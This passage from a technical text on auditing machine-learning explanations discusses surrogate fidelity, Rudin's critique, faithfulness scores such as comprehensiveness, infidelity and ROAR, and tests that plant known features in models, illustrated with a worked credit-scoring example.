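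The two measures of fidelity rank the surrogates in opposite orders. The narrowest surrogate is exact for everybody with a short history or high utilisation, and 4 points too low for people with neither. These errors greatly reduce its R², but the lender approves all those people anyway, so no decision changes. If the cut-off were 5, the first and last surrogates in the table would each get 15 decisions right. A fidelity figure means little unless the auditor also states the inputs, the measure and, for decisions, the cut-off.

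LIME's components must be present or absent, so the auditor also has to choose how to represent numerical features. One option is to cut a feature's range into bands and make "falls in the same band as this applicant" the component. Suppose the lender counts utilisation above 70 per cent as high, the applicant is at 72 per cent, and the auditor cuts the range at 25, 50 and 75. If the auditor fills in random values, only a fifth of those in the applicant's band (50 to 75) are high, compared with a third of those in the other bands. The surrogate therefore gives the applicant's utilisation a negative weight, as if it had helped the application, when it actually counted against it by 4 points. The weight is correct for the band as a whole but badly wrong for someone at 72 per cent.

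The LIME algorithm, as Ribeiro and colleagues wrote it, takes only the model, the case being explained, a measure of closeness and a limit on the explanation's length. It does not require training data, although *Risk mitigation in algorithmic accountability* (Unceta, Nin and Pujol, 2020) lists LIME among the tools that always do. Real data become useful when the auditor has to choose bands for numeric features or decide what counts as close.

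Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is very irregular even near the case. They propose using the variants to estimate how faithful the surrogate is and showing the user that estimate. This can reveal a poor fit, but it would not have revealed either of the problems above, because a surrogate can fit well for the wrong band or an unsuitable width.

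### Equally good surrogates with different reasons

Suppose that, among the lender's real applicants, everyone with a short history also has high utilisation and nobody else does. On these people the product H·U equals H, and it also equals U. The following surrogates all have an R² of exactly 1:

- 4·H + 3·D + 2.5·Q
- 4·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q
- 2·H + 2·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q

The main reason for the refusal is a short credit history in the first surrogate, high utilisation in the second and delinquency in the third. An applicant who believed the first would wait for years, while one who believed the second would pay down a credit card. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish between the surrogates, because all three make the same prediction for every applicant the lender has seen.

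Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but a surrogate can leave one out and still fit well if the correlation is strong. If half of the applicants have each factor, and history and utilisation disagree for only one applicant in ten, the best surrogate without utilisation still reaches an R² of about 0.91. The surrogate that used all four factors on evenly spread inputs reached only 0.85. The auditor might well prefer the surrogate without utilisation, since it fits well and is shorter.

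The ICO describes a related difficulty, the "Rashomon effect", in which different models fit the same data equally well but rely on very different features. It discusses the effect in connection with permutation importance, but the effect applies to surrogates too. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and compared them pair by pair. On average, 52 per cent of the corresponding questions were identical with 2,000 samples for each question, and 67 per cent with 20,000. For an older method that used the same clusters but found fewer new cases for the lower questions, the figures were 22 and 25 per cent. Some of the variation between trees therefore comes from too few queries, and an auditor can reduce it by making more.

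The auditor can also use queries to separate the tied factors, by inventing one applicant with a short history and low utilisation and another with a long history and high utilisation. Neither gets the extra 4 points, which rules out all three surrogates and suggests that the lender uses the product of the two factors. But such people never apply. Real inputs show which combinations occur and how often, and so how much of the lender's business each surrogate covers. They cannot show which of several perfectly matching surrogates resembles the lender's calculation.

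Evidence from a surrogate should be combined with direct tests of the model. Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a program that balances a pole on a moving cart, and concluded from the tree that the program's actions depended on the cart's position, which should not matter. They suggest that position and speed are so closely correlated in the simulation that the program can use either. But for the same reason, the surrogate could use position even if the program uses speed. An auditor can test this directly by changing the position in a query, keeping the speed fixed, and checking whether the program acts differently.

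### Comparing scores with outcomes

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes an audit that needs no queries, only a table of real cases with the model's scores and what later happened. The auditor fits one transparent model to the scores (the mimic model) and another of the same type to the outcomes (the outcome model), then compares them feature by feature. A difference shows where the audited model treats a feature as more or less risky than the outcomes justified.

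Both models add up a separate curve for each feature, and the auditor can include terms for pairs of features. A pair term could represent H·U exactly. If the mimic model gave the pair 4 points and the outcome model gave it 1, the lender would be overestimating the risk of people with both problems. With the cut-off at 6, though, the only people with both problems who have repayment records are those with no delinquency and no inquiries.

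Tan and colleagues first tried the mimic model on two scores they already knew something about. One was a simple published formula for the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon, with weights of 3, 1 and 1 on three circumstances. From 126,457 stops with 40 features, the mimic model recovered the three weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The other was the Chicago police's score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police said they used eight of the 16 features in the data. The mimic model gave weight only to those eight, and none to the others, which included race and sex, even though the unused features had some predictive value in the outcome model.

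They then turned to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, using data that ProPublica journalists had obtained from a Florida county. The effect of previous offences matched in the mimic and outcome models. But the mimic model gave African Americans a higher risk than the outcomes warranted and white people a lower one. It also rated women's risk too high and that of people aged 18 and 19 too low. Tan and colleagues add that the outcomes may reflect past discrimination.

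Fidelity on COMPAS was poor. On a scale from 1 to 10, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 2 points, and a far more flexible random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 more people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. The likely cause is that COMPAS uses information missing from ProPublica's data, and Tan and colleagues devised a test for this. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic and outcome models should tend to make errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. Here outcomes do help an auditor judge a surrogate, by indicating that its data are incomplete.

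The fourth score came from LendingClub, and the data covered loans from 2007 to 2011. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than later. The mimic model showed the same pattern much more weakly, which may mean the lender updated its score slowly. The data include only loans that LendingClub financed.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that nobody should rely on such explanations for serious decisions. She says a surrogate cannot match an opaque model perfectly, because the opaque model would then be unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong about the rest, and users who do not know which cases those are cannot trust it. More importantly, she argues, a surrogate can give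 the same outputs as the model while using completely different features.

Rudin's example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. The journalists fitted a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can reproduce the scores partly through race even if COMPAS never uses it. This objection also limits what Tan and colleagues' result can show. In the Chicago data, which contained the features the police used, the mimic model gave race no weight. In the COMPAS data, where important features are probably missing, race may be a proxy for them. The finding that the scores treat African Americans as riskier than their outcomes warrant can still hold, because it is about the scores, not how COMPAS calculates them.

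The objection based on 90 per cent agreement is the weaker of the two for an auditor who can query the model. One query shows whether the surrogate and the model agree on a particular applicant, so the auditor can find out which applicants fall in the other 10 per cent. Such queries can't settle the second objection, as the three perfect surrogates for tied factors show. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions", which fits what an auditor can establish with them.

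Some of Rudin's opponents accept that surrogates are approximate but still consider them useful. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them to scientific models, which contain deliberate simplifications but still help people understand the world, provided that users know where the simplifications fail. This condition is easy to meet for the credit model, because the auditor can state that the global surrogate is 1 point off and in which direction. For a model with thirty features, the auditor usually has only an average fidelity, which does not show where the errors lie. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) separates accounts of how a model works internally from accounts of how it behaved, and puts surrogates in the second group. This distinction removes much of the conflict with Rudin, but it does not help much if an applicant wants to know the lender's real reason.

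Critics in medicine go further and overstate the case. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports their view that any match between such an explanation and the system's reasoning is a matter of chance, and that the explanations are mere rationalisations. But the global surrogate for the credit model gets the weights of delinquency and inquiries exactly right because those factors act independently and the inputs varied them independently.

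Approximate explanations have also exposed real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94 per cent accuracy on its test data. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheist group. On new websites about the two subjects, the program's accuracy fell to 57 per cent. An auditor can test such a finding directly by deleting "Posting" from a message and querying the program again. The ICO likewise recommends surrogates for diagnosing and improving models and for exposing bias, but adds that a surrogate simple enough to understand may be too simple to represent the whole model.

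Rudin recommends using transparent models from the start. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information, and that complex models seldom do much better on data with meaningful features. An auditor cannot replace the lender's model, but Koshiyama and colleagues note that one with outcome access can build competing models. The auditor can then test whether the lender's opaque model is more accurate than a transparent one. Tan and colleagues' results support Rudin's view. They measured how often a model ranks a person who reoffended above one who did not, and found 73 per cent for a weighted sum, 75 per cent for their transparent model with pair terms and 73 per cent for a random forest. On the LendingClub loans, the three figures were 69, 69 and 68 per cent.

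Craven and Shavlik had found the opposite in 1996, when neural networks beat ordinary decision trees on all four of their data sets, with 84.5 per cent accuracy against 71.0 on heart disease. But the tree that Trepan extracted from the heart-disease network reached 81.8 per cent, so it kept most of the network's advantage in a readable form. Unceta and colleagues propose replacing the opaque model with a transparent copy. Explanations drawn from the copy would then describe how decisions are actually made, whether or not they described the original model.

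## Measuring whether an explanation is accurate

An auditor can test a surrogate by comparing its outputs with the model's, but a list of reasons has no outputs to compare. Suppose the lender tells the denied applicant that it refused mainly because of delinquency and many inquiries. This could mean that removing these two factors would lower the score more than removing any other two. That is false, because removing the short history and the delinquency lowers it more. It could also mean that these two factors alone produce a higher score than any other two, or that they have the largest Shapley values, both of which are true. The auditor therefore has to determine what the explanation means before measuring its accuracy.

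### Accuracy, plausibility and usefulness

A plausible explanation convinces people, but it may not give the model's actual reasons. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measured both plausibility and accuracy on seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. They ranked the words of each text by attention (weights that a network uses internally to combine words), by gradients (how strongly the output responds to tiny changes), by LIME, and at random.

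In one collection, the model reads reports on medical trials and judges whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change some outcome. Attention matched the human markings far better than the other rankings did, scoring 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the rest scored below 0.02. But deleting the words that attention ranked highest changed the model's confidence no more than deleting random words. The model was poor at this task, and DeYoung and colleagues note that the rankings differ little for poor models. On film reviews, where the model did very well, attention again matched the human markings better than LIME did (0.42 against 0.28), but deleting attention's top words reduced the model's confidence by less (0.13 against 0.19). LIME had an advantage in the deletion test because it fits its weights to texts with words missing.

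An explanation's accuracy is also distinct from its usefulness. A short credit history is an accurate reason for the refusal, but the applicant can only wait for it to lengthen. If a notice cited late payments that the model did not use, it would be inaccurate, but the applicant might still benefit from paying on time. An explanation's accuracy also doesn't depend on how well the model predicts. If inquiries had nothing to do with default, the lender's score would predict default less well, but it would still be accurate to say that inquiries added 2.5 points to the score.

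### Scores for a list of reasons

DeYoung and colleagues test a list *R* by removing the items on it, and then by removing everything else:

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with only *R*)

In their experiments, *f* is the probability the model gives to its original answer, and removal means deleting words. In the credit model, *f* can be the log-odds score, and removing a factor means giving it the reference applicant's value. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the real reasons should lower the score. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because it measures how much the score drops when only the listed reasons are kept.

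| Two-item list for the denied applicant | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| History and delinquency | 7 | 6.5 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 7 | 6.5 |
| History and inquiries | 6.5 | 7 |
| Utilisation and inquiries | 6.5 | 7 |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| History and utilisation | 4 | 5.5 |

The list of history and delinquency scores better than the list of delinquency and inquiries on comprehensiveness (7 against 5.5, where higher is better) but worse on sufficiency (6.5 against 4, where lower is better). The ranking reverses because of the product H·U. Removing the short history is enough to remove the product's 4 points, so a list that names only one of the two factors scores well on comprehensiveness. It scores badly on sufficiency because a short history adds nothing without high utilisation.

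Converting the log-odds to probabilities would keep the two lists in the same order for this applicant but change the gap between them. With 7 subtracted from every score, as in the more realistic scorecard, the comprehensiveness of the two lists becomes 0.91 and 0.88, nearly a tie. When scores are averaged over many applicants, the ranking of two explanation methods could therefore depend on whether the scores are in probabilities or log-odds.

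An auditor should also compare only lists of equal length, because a list of all four factors gets perfect marks on both scores. DeYoung and colleagues either set the length to the average length of the human markings or average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

### Scores for attributions

An attribution contains numbers, so an auditor can treat it as a set of predictions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, do this with a score they call infidelity:

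INFD = E[ ( Σ *I*ᵢ·φᵢ − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)) )² ]

Here φᵢ is the number the attribution gives to feature *i*, and *I* is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution the auditor chooses. The sum is the drop in score that the attribution predicts for this change, and *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better. When the change removes yes-or-no factors, the predicted drop is the sum of their attributions.

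A related score, faithfulness correlation, comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020). As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the auditor removes random, equally sized sets of features and calculates the correlation between predicted and actual drops. A perfect score is 1.

The table shows both scores for two attributions for the denied applicant. The removal attribution (4, 4, 3, 2.5) assigns each factor the drop that occurs when the auditor removes only that factor. The Shapley attribution is (2, 2, 3, 2.5).

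| Factors removed together | Infidelity, removal | Infidelity, Shapley | Correlation, removal | Correlation, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| Two | 2.67 | 2.67 | −0.34 | 0.45 |
| Three | 8 | 2 | −0.92 | 0.95 |
| All four | 16 | 0 | – | – |

The removal attribution predicts the effect of every single removal exactly. The Shapley values are 2 points too low for history and for utilisation, which gives squared errors of 4, 4, 0 and 0 and an average of 2. When all four factors are removed together, the removal attribution predicts a drop of 13.5 instead of 9.5, an infidelity of 4² = 16, while the Shapley values add up to exactly 9.5. Correlation can't be computed in this case because there is only one set of four. An auditor who looked only at correlations would think the Shapley values worse than useless if they tested single removals, and the removal attribution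 worse than useless if they tested sets of three.

Yeh and colleagues prove that this dependence is general. If the auditor removes one feature at a time, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the list of measured drops in the model's output. If the auditor makes tiny changes to single features, the gradient has the lowest infidelity. If the auditor removes random sets of features, drawn with the weights that Kernel SHAP uses, the Shapley values do. Yeh and colleagues present these results as a way to unify existing methods, but the results also mean that the choice of changes largely determines which method scores best. An auditor who tested a provider's Shapley values with Kernel SHAP's weights would find them optimal for any model.

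Some choices of what to remove make the test very weak. If the auditor only ever removes everything at once, any attribution that adds up to the right total has an infidelity of 0, even one that assigns all 9.5 points to inquiries. But no attribution can pass every test on this applicant, because single removals require 4 points each for history and utilisation, while removing both together requires a total of 4 points for the pair. An attribution adds up four separate numbers, so it cannot represent a product. Theorems in the next section generalise conflicts of this kind.

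### Curves and small disturbances

Other scores use only the order in which an attribution ranks the features. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced two of them in 2018 for image classifiers. For the deletion curve, the auditor removes the features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's score after each step. For the insertion curve, the auditor starts from a blurred image, or here from the reference applicant, and restores the features in the same order. In both cases the result is the area under the curve,

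area = (1/*n*) · Σ (*f*ₖ₋₁ + *f*ₖ) / 2, for *k* from 1 to *n*

where *f*ₖ is the score after *k* of the *n* steps. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly under deletion (small area) and rise quickly under insertion (large area).

| Order of the factors | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| History, delinquency, inquiries, utilisation | 3.2 | 3.3 |
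| Delinquency, inquiries, history, utilisation (Shapley) | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| History, utilisation, delinquency, inquiries (removal) | 4.6 | 3.9 |

The order that starts with history and delinquency has the smallest deletion area of any order, but the smallest insertion area of these three. The removal attribution does worst on deletion, even though it correctly gives the effect of removing each factor. Its second step is wasted because removing the high utilisation changes nothing once the short history is gone.

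Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a software package for testing explanation methods, disturb features slightly instead of removing them. Their two scores for the *k* highest-ranked features are

PGI = E[ |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ], with small random noise added to the top *k* features

PGU = E[ |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ], with the noise added to all the other features

PGI stands for "prediction gap on important feature perturbation" and should be high. PGU is the equivalent for unimportant features and should be low. Agarwal and colleagues combine the results for all values of *k* into one number.

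Adding small noise to a feature measures something different from removing it. Suppose again that the lender counts utilisation above 70 per cent as high, and that the applicant is at 95. Noise of a few percentage points never brings the applicant below 70, so naming utilisation does not raise an explanation's PGI, although lowering utilisation far enough would take 4 points off the lender's score. Both measures also ignore direction, so a feature that helped the applicant counts as much as one that hurt.

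On data about 9,871 home-equity credit lines, with a logistic regression as the model, LIME and plain gradients had a PGI of 0.076, while SHAP reached only 0.045, barely above the 0.039 of a random ranking. SHAP's low PGI doesn't show that its values are false, because they measure the effect of the applicant's difference from the average, while PGI measures how the model's score responds to small changes. A logistic regression is a weighted sum of features (in log-odds), and for such a sum the interventional Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with an average income therefore gets a Shapley value of zero for income, however heavily the model weights it. Noise in income still changes the score, because its effect depends only on the weight. Another method in the comparison, which multiplies the gradient by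 the applicant's value, had almost the same PGI as SHAP (0.046).

### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin and colleagues offer a common description of these scores. To define a score, someone has to choose which inputs to compare with the original (the comparisons), what counts in the explanation's favour at each of them (the assessment), and how to combine the results (the aggregation). In symbols,

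accuracy of *e* = *A* [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

where *e* is the explanation, ν the distribution of comparisons, ℓ the assessment of one comparison ω, and *A* the aggregation. They rewrite eight published scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The eighth, the area over the perturbation curve, is a close relative of the deletion curve.

| Score | Comparisons | In the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
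|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | Predicted drop close to the actual drop | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size removed | Predicted and actual drops that vary together | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Listed features removed | Large drop | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features removed step by step | Large drops | Mean |
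| PGI | Noise in top-ranked features | Large change in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | All but the listed features removed | Small drop | One comparison |
| Insertion area | Top-ranked features restored step by step | High scores | Weighted mean |
| PGU | Noise in the other features | Small change in either direction | Mean |

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why such scores might disagree: people may mean different things by accuracy, they may fill in a shared but incomplete idea differently, or they may measure the same quantity with different errors. They favour the second. All eight scores judge an explanation by the model's outputs, so they share a standard, but each defines a different quantity. The explanations don't settle which quantity to measure, because they can be read in different ways. A list may mean that the decision depends on its items or that the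 items are enough to produce it. An attribution may predict changes in the model's score, rank the features or only identify the top few. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, had also noted that metrics for explanations disagree because they reflect different conceptions of explainability.

They also prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank a different explanation of the same output first. In the credit example, the removal attribution has perfect infidelity for single removals, but the two features with its largest numbers, history and utilisation, form the list with the lowest comprehensiveness of all six.

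If the right score depends on what the explanation is for, a provider could calculate all eight scores and then choose a purpose that suits the most flattering one. The auditor can prevent this by writing down the claim, the comparisons and the aggregation method before seeing any results.

### A bank's reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to a procedure for writing denial notices that Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. The procedure groups related features into factors, calculates baseline Shapley values against an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest values. This is mathematically equivalent to choosing the list of factors that scores highest on a particular test. The test switches random groups of factors to their reference values, using Kernel SHAP's weights, and the score is the correlation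 between the resulting drop in the model's output and the share of the listed factors that are in the group. The bank's researchers did not present their procedure as a measure of accuracy, but rewriting it this way exposes choices that someone has to justify.

One is the reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference who only just qualifies, because a notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them. The official commentary on Regulation B, the US rule that requires accurate reasons, gives an example comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but illustrate their procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

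In the credit model, the choice of reference applicant changes both factors named in the notice. With the cut-off at 6, the approved applicants closest to refusal score 5.5, and all of them have both delinquency and many inquiries. If the reference is the one with a long history and low utilisation, the Shapley values are 2 for history, 2 for utilisation and 0 for the other two factors. The notice then names history and utilisation, instead of the delinquency and inquiries it names when the reference is the spotless applicant.

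How to treat joint effects is harder to settle. As the denied applicant's two-item list showed, splitting the 4 points of H·U can keep both factors off the notice. Ranking factors by their single-removal drops would avoid this, but it could omit both factors in other cases. If the lender added 4 points when an applicant had a short history, high utilisation or both, removing one factor from an applicant with both would change nothing, so both drops would be 0 and neither factor would appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the notice's purposes give a reason to choose a reference near the cut-off but do not settle how to divide joint effects. They leave the bank's assessment and aggregation for later work.

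### Are some scores simply bad measurements?

A rival view is that some scores are unreliable, as several studies cited by Shanklin and colleagues suggest. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) applied reliability tests from psychology to scores for image explanations and found that the scores did not measure the same thing. Chan and colleagues (2022) compared scores by how often they rated accurate explanations above random ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) concluded that some scores were not reliable enough for practical use.

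An auditor can calculate every score for the credit model exactly, without sampling or noise, so imprecise measurement cannot explain the disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues expect scores to measure different things, so that finding doesn't count against them. But their argument doesn't make every score a good one, because a score can still be a poor measure of the claim it is meant to test. Removing features gives a specific reason to suspect this.

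### Inputs unlike the training data

Most of these scores use the model's output for inputs with features missing, so unrealistic inputs can distort them too. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) notes that in insertion and deletion tests, the output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the missing features mattered.

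Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much removing pixels can reduce a network's accuracy. Their network correctly classified 76.7 per cent of images from ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

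DeYoung and colleagues' results may show the same problem in text. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the model was on average more confident when it saw only LIME's top words than when it saw the whole passage. LIME may have left out the words that counted against the answer, or the model may respond erratically to fragments, and the score is not enough to tell which.

With tabular data, the way a lender stores its features can alone reverse a ranking. If the product H·U is a separate input, as in the earlier example, an auditor who removes the short history and the delinquency may leave the product at 1. The comprehensiveness of the list containing those two features then drops from 7 to 3, below the 5.5 for the list containing delinquency and inquiries.

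### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues address this problem with remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They replace the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest in every training and test image, train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy means a better ranking. Because the new network has trained on altered images, the fall should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels, replacing several different fractions of the pixels and training five networks each time. Three basic methods that use gradients did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine the results for 15 noisy copies of each image did much better.

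The retrained network is not the model under audit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. They also concede that accuracy may not fall when another feature carries the same information. Suppose a lender's model uses only utilisation, and its applicants have high utilisation exactly when they have a short history. Without utilisation, the retrained model uses history instead and predicts equally well. An explanation that correctly names utilisation then scores poorly under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing more and more features and watching for a sudden fall in accuracy. This would show that a group of features was redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

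Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data has a similar weakness. Only four of the 16 features carried information about the answer, and they tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those 12 were removed. With retraining, it held until informative features were removed, which they count as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features also shared a common source of noise, and a linear model can use the uninformative ones to subtract that noise from the others. The original model probably relied on them for this. If so, the test without retraining correctly showed that the model used these features, even though ROAR correctly showed that the answer could be predicted from the data without them.

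*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained model can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Similarly, if an auditor blanks each applicant's top-ranked reason in a credit data set, a blank under "delinquency" suggests that the applicant was delinquent. The retrained model can use the blank in place of the fact it was supposed to hide.

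Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed more directly, in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, that a good ROAR result need not mean an accurate explanation. They blurred maps of each pixel's importance without using the image or the model. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that such blurring cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections, and another form of smoothing improved it in 74. The differences were sometimes small, and the comparisons were not independent because they shared images and networks. On ROAD, a variant meant to avoid some of ROAR's problems, blurring improved the result in 78 comparisons and the other smoothing in 76.

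The likely cause is that blurred maps select compact patches for removal instead of scattered pixels. A network can often infer the content of scattered pixels from their neighbours. Song and colleagues randomly removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle. A retrained network still identified 71 per cent of the birds when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28 per cent when they formed a rectangle. Neither way of choosing pixels uses the model, so the difference in results cannot mean that one reflects the model more accurately.

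Song and colleagues' formal counterexample can be illustrated with lending. Suppose only delinquency predicts default, and inquiries are irrelevant. Half the lenders use a model based on delinquency, and half use one based on inquiries. One explanation method correctly names the feature each lender uses. Another always names delinquency, regardless of the model. Removing delinquency leaves the retrained model unable to predict default, while removing inquiries doesn't reduce its accuracy, so ROAR ranks the method that ignores the model above the correct one.

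### The model or the world

The counterexample works because ROAR trains new models to predict the true answers. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR's results are more informative about the important features of a data set than about a particular model. This can be useful, but someone auditing explanations first needs to learn about the model.

Agarwal and colleagues show that the features a model relies on can differ from the features that determine the true answers. In their example, the true answers depend only on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model can rely on C and D and still predict very well. An explanation that names C and D is then correct, but it would fail a test based on what determines the true answers.

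An auditor can measure the accuracy of a particular explanation at Level 2, although the ladder of access places accuracy at Level 4, where the auditor gets recorded outcomes. None of the eight scores that Shanklin and colleagues describe uses an outcome. To calculate any of them, an auditor needs the explanation, the model's outputs for the original and altered inputs, and a rule for altering them. Input access improves the test because the auditor can choose realistic comparisons and average over the people whom the lender assesses. ROAR does need outcomes, but it also needs the training data and training procedure, which puts it at Level 6.

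The auditor needs to see the model's numerical score. Suppose the lender returns only "approved" or "refused", with the cut-off at 6. Removing any two of the denied applicant's four factors then leads to approval, and so does keeping only two. All six two-factor lists therefore have the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the auditor cannot use these tests to tell them apart.

Whether the reasons are true in the world is a separate question, and answering it requires data on outcomes. Queries to the lender's model can confirm "Delinquency added 3 points to your score," but not "You are a greater risk because you have paid late." The second is a claim about borrowers, and it may be false even if the model scores late payers as riskier. Repayment records can show whether people with late payments default more often than otherwise similar people, but not whether the late payments cause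 the defaults. Even this comparison is impossible for people like the denied applicant, because the lender has no repayment records for those it refuses.

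## Testing explanation methods on models whose workings are known

Scores for the accuracy of explanations disagree partly because nobody can look up the real reasons for an ordinary model's outputs. Calibration avoids this problem by testing an explanation method on a model built so that the reasons are known. The researcher counts how often the method recovers them. This count measures the method rather than any particular explanation of a lender's model, so it helps an auditor only if the test models resemble the one under audit.

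The credit model allows a test of this kind because its formula is known. But real models learn from data, so a researcher who wants to know what a trained model relies on has to control what it can learn. Other tests require parameter access because they scramble a network's parameters or train hidden behaviours into language models.

### Planting a reason

Adding a feature that predicts the answer does not guarantee that a model will use only that feature. Suppose a researcher adds a code to a lender's records that is 1 for everyone who defaulted and 0 for everyone else. A model trained on these records could predict perfectly from the code alone, but it might also use delinquency and utilisation, and the researcher would not know how much.

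Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, limit how accurate a model can be without using a feature they add. They first keep each true answer with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, so no model can expect an accuracy above the larger of *r* and 1 − *r* from the original features. At *r* = 0.5, the new answers are random, and the original features can't help predict them. The researchers then add a mark to the inputs that depends on the new answers. A model that then gets about 95 per cent of a few hundred fresh cases right must be using the mark.

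The model may also use the absence of a mark. If one class of images has a watermark at the top and the other has it at the bottom, a model can tell them apart by looking only at the top edge. An attribution that highlights an empty top edge may therefore be correct, and Zhou and colleagues count both edges as correct regions to highlight.

Zhou and colleagues argue that some earlier tests only seemed to have a known answer. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) used images in which certain features were supposed to matter more than others. According to Zhou and colleagues, a foreground object that goes with the answer should get high attributions in that test, even though the model could rely on the background alone. They also found that in another test, where every dog had one kind of background and every bird another, a model could reach high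 accuracy from either the animal or the background alone, so nobody could say in advance which one a given model would use.

### How often methods find the planted reason

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image networks, each to distinguish two similar bird species. They set *r* to 0.5 and marked one class with a blur, a change of brightness or hue, noise, or a watermark. The 70 networks that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy relied almost entirely on the marked area, so nearly all of an attribution should fall inside it.

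SHAP came closest of the five methods tested, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution inside the area. But the area covered 40 per cent of the image on average, so attribution spread at random would have scored about 40 per cent. The methods were also more reliable when a watermark was present than when its absence was the reason for the model's output. SHAP did better on more visible watermarks, but people most need help with those they would overlook.

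In a similar experiment, Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network classified over 97 per cent of reviews correctly, which it could only do by using these articles. The articles made up 7.9 per cent of the text and received 8.6 per cent of the network's attention. Their share of attention averaged 10.3 per cent over 11 training runs, whereas a correct attribution would give them 100 per cent.

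Models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone did much better, and nearly all of them picked out the right words. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and the rest were random. One of the two types of model often selected useless articles and missed useful ones. A selection can therefore contain irrelevant words even when the classifier sees only the selected words.

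### Why success may not carry over

Testers usually plant a single strong reason that is unrelated to the other features, which makes the test easy. If a lender's score were 4·M, where M is the mark, then removing features, adding them, partial dependence and Shapley values would all assign 4 points to M and 0 to everything else. The methods disagree about the credit model because it contains the product H·U, and a test with a single mark contains no products. An auditor who expects interactions or correlated features has to plant those too.

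More realistic tests have less certain answers. Zhou and colleagues also raised *r* from 0.5 towards 1, so that the original images regained some of their predictive value. For a nearly perfect model, the mark's Shapley share of the accuracy is then at least 1.5 − *r*. At *r* = 0.8, any share from 70 to 100 per cent could be correct, so the test can show that a method is wrong only if the share it reports is outside this range.

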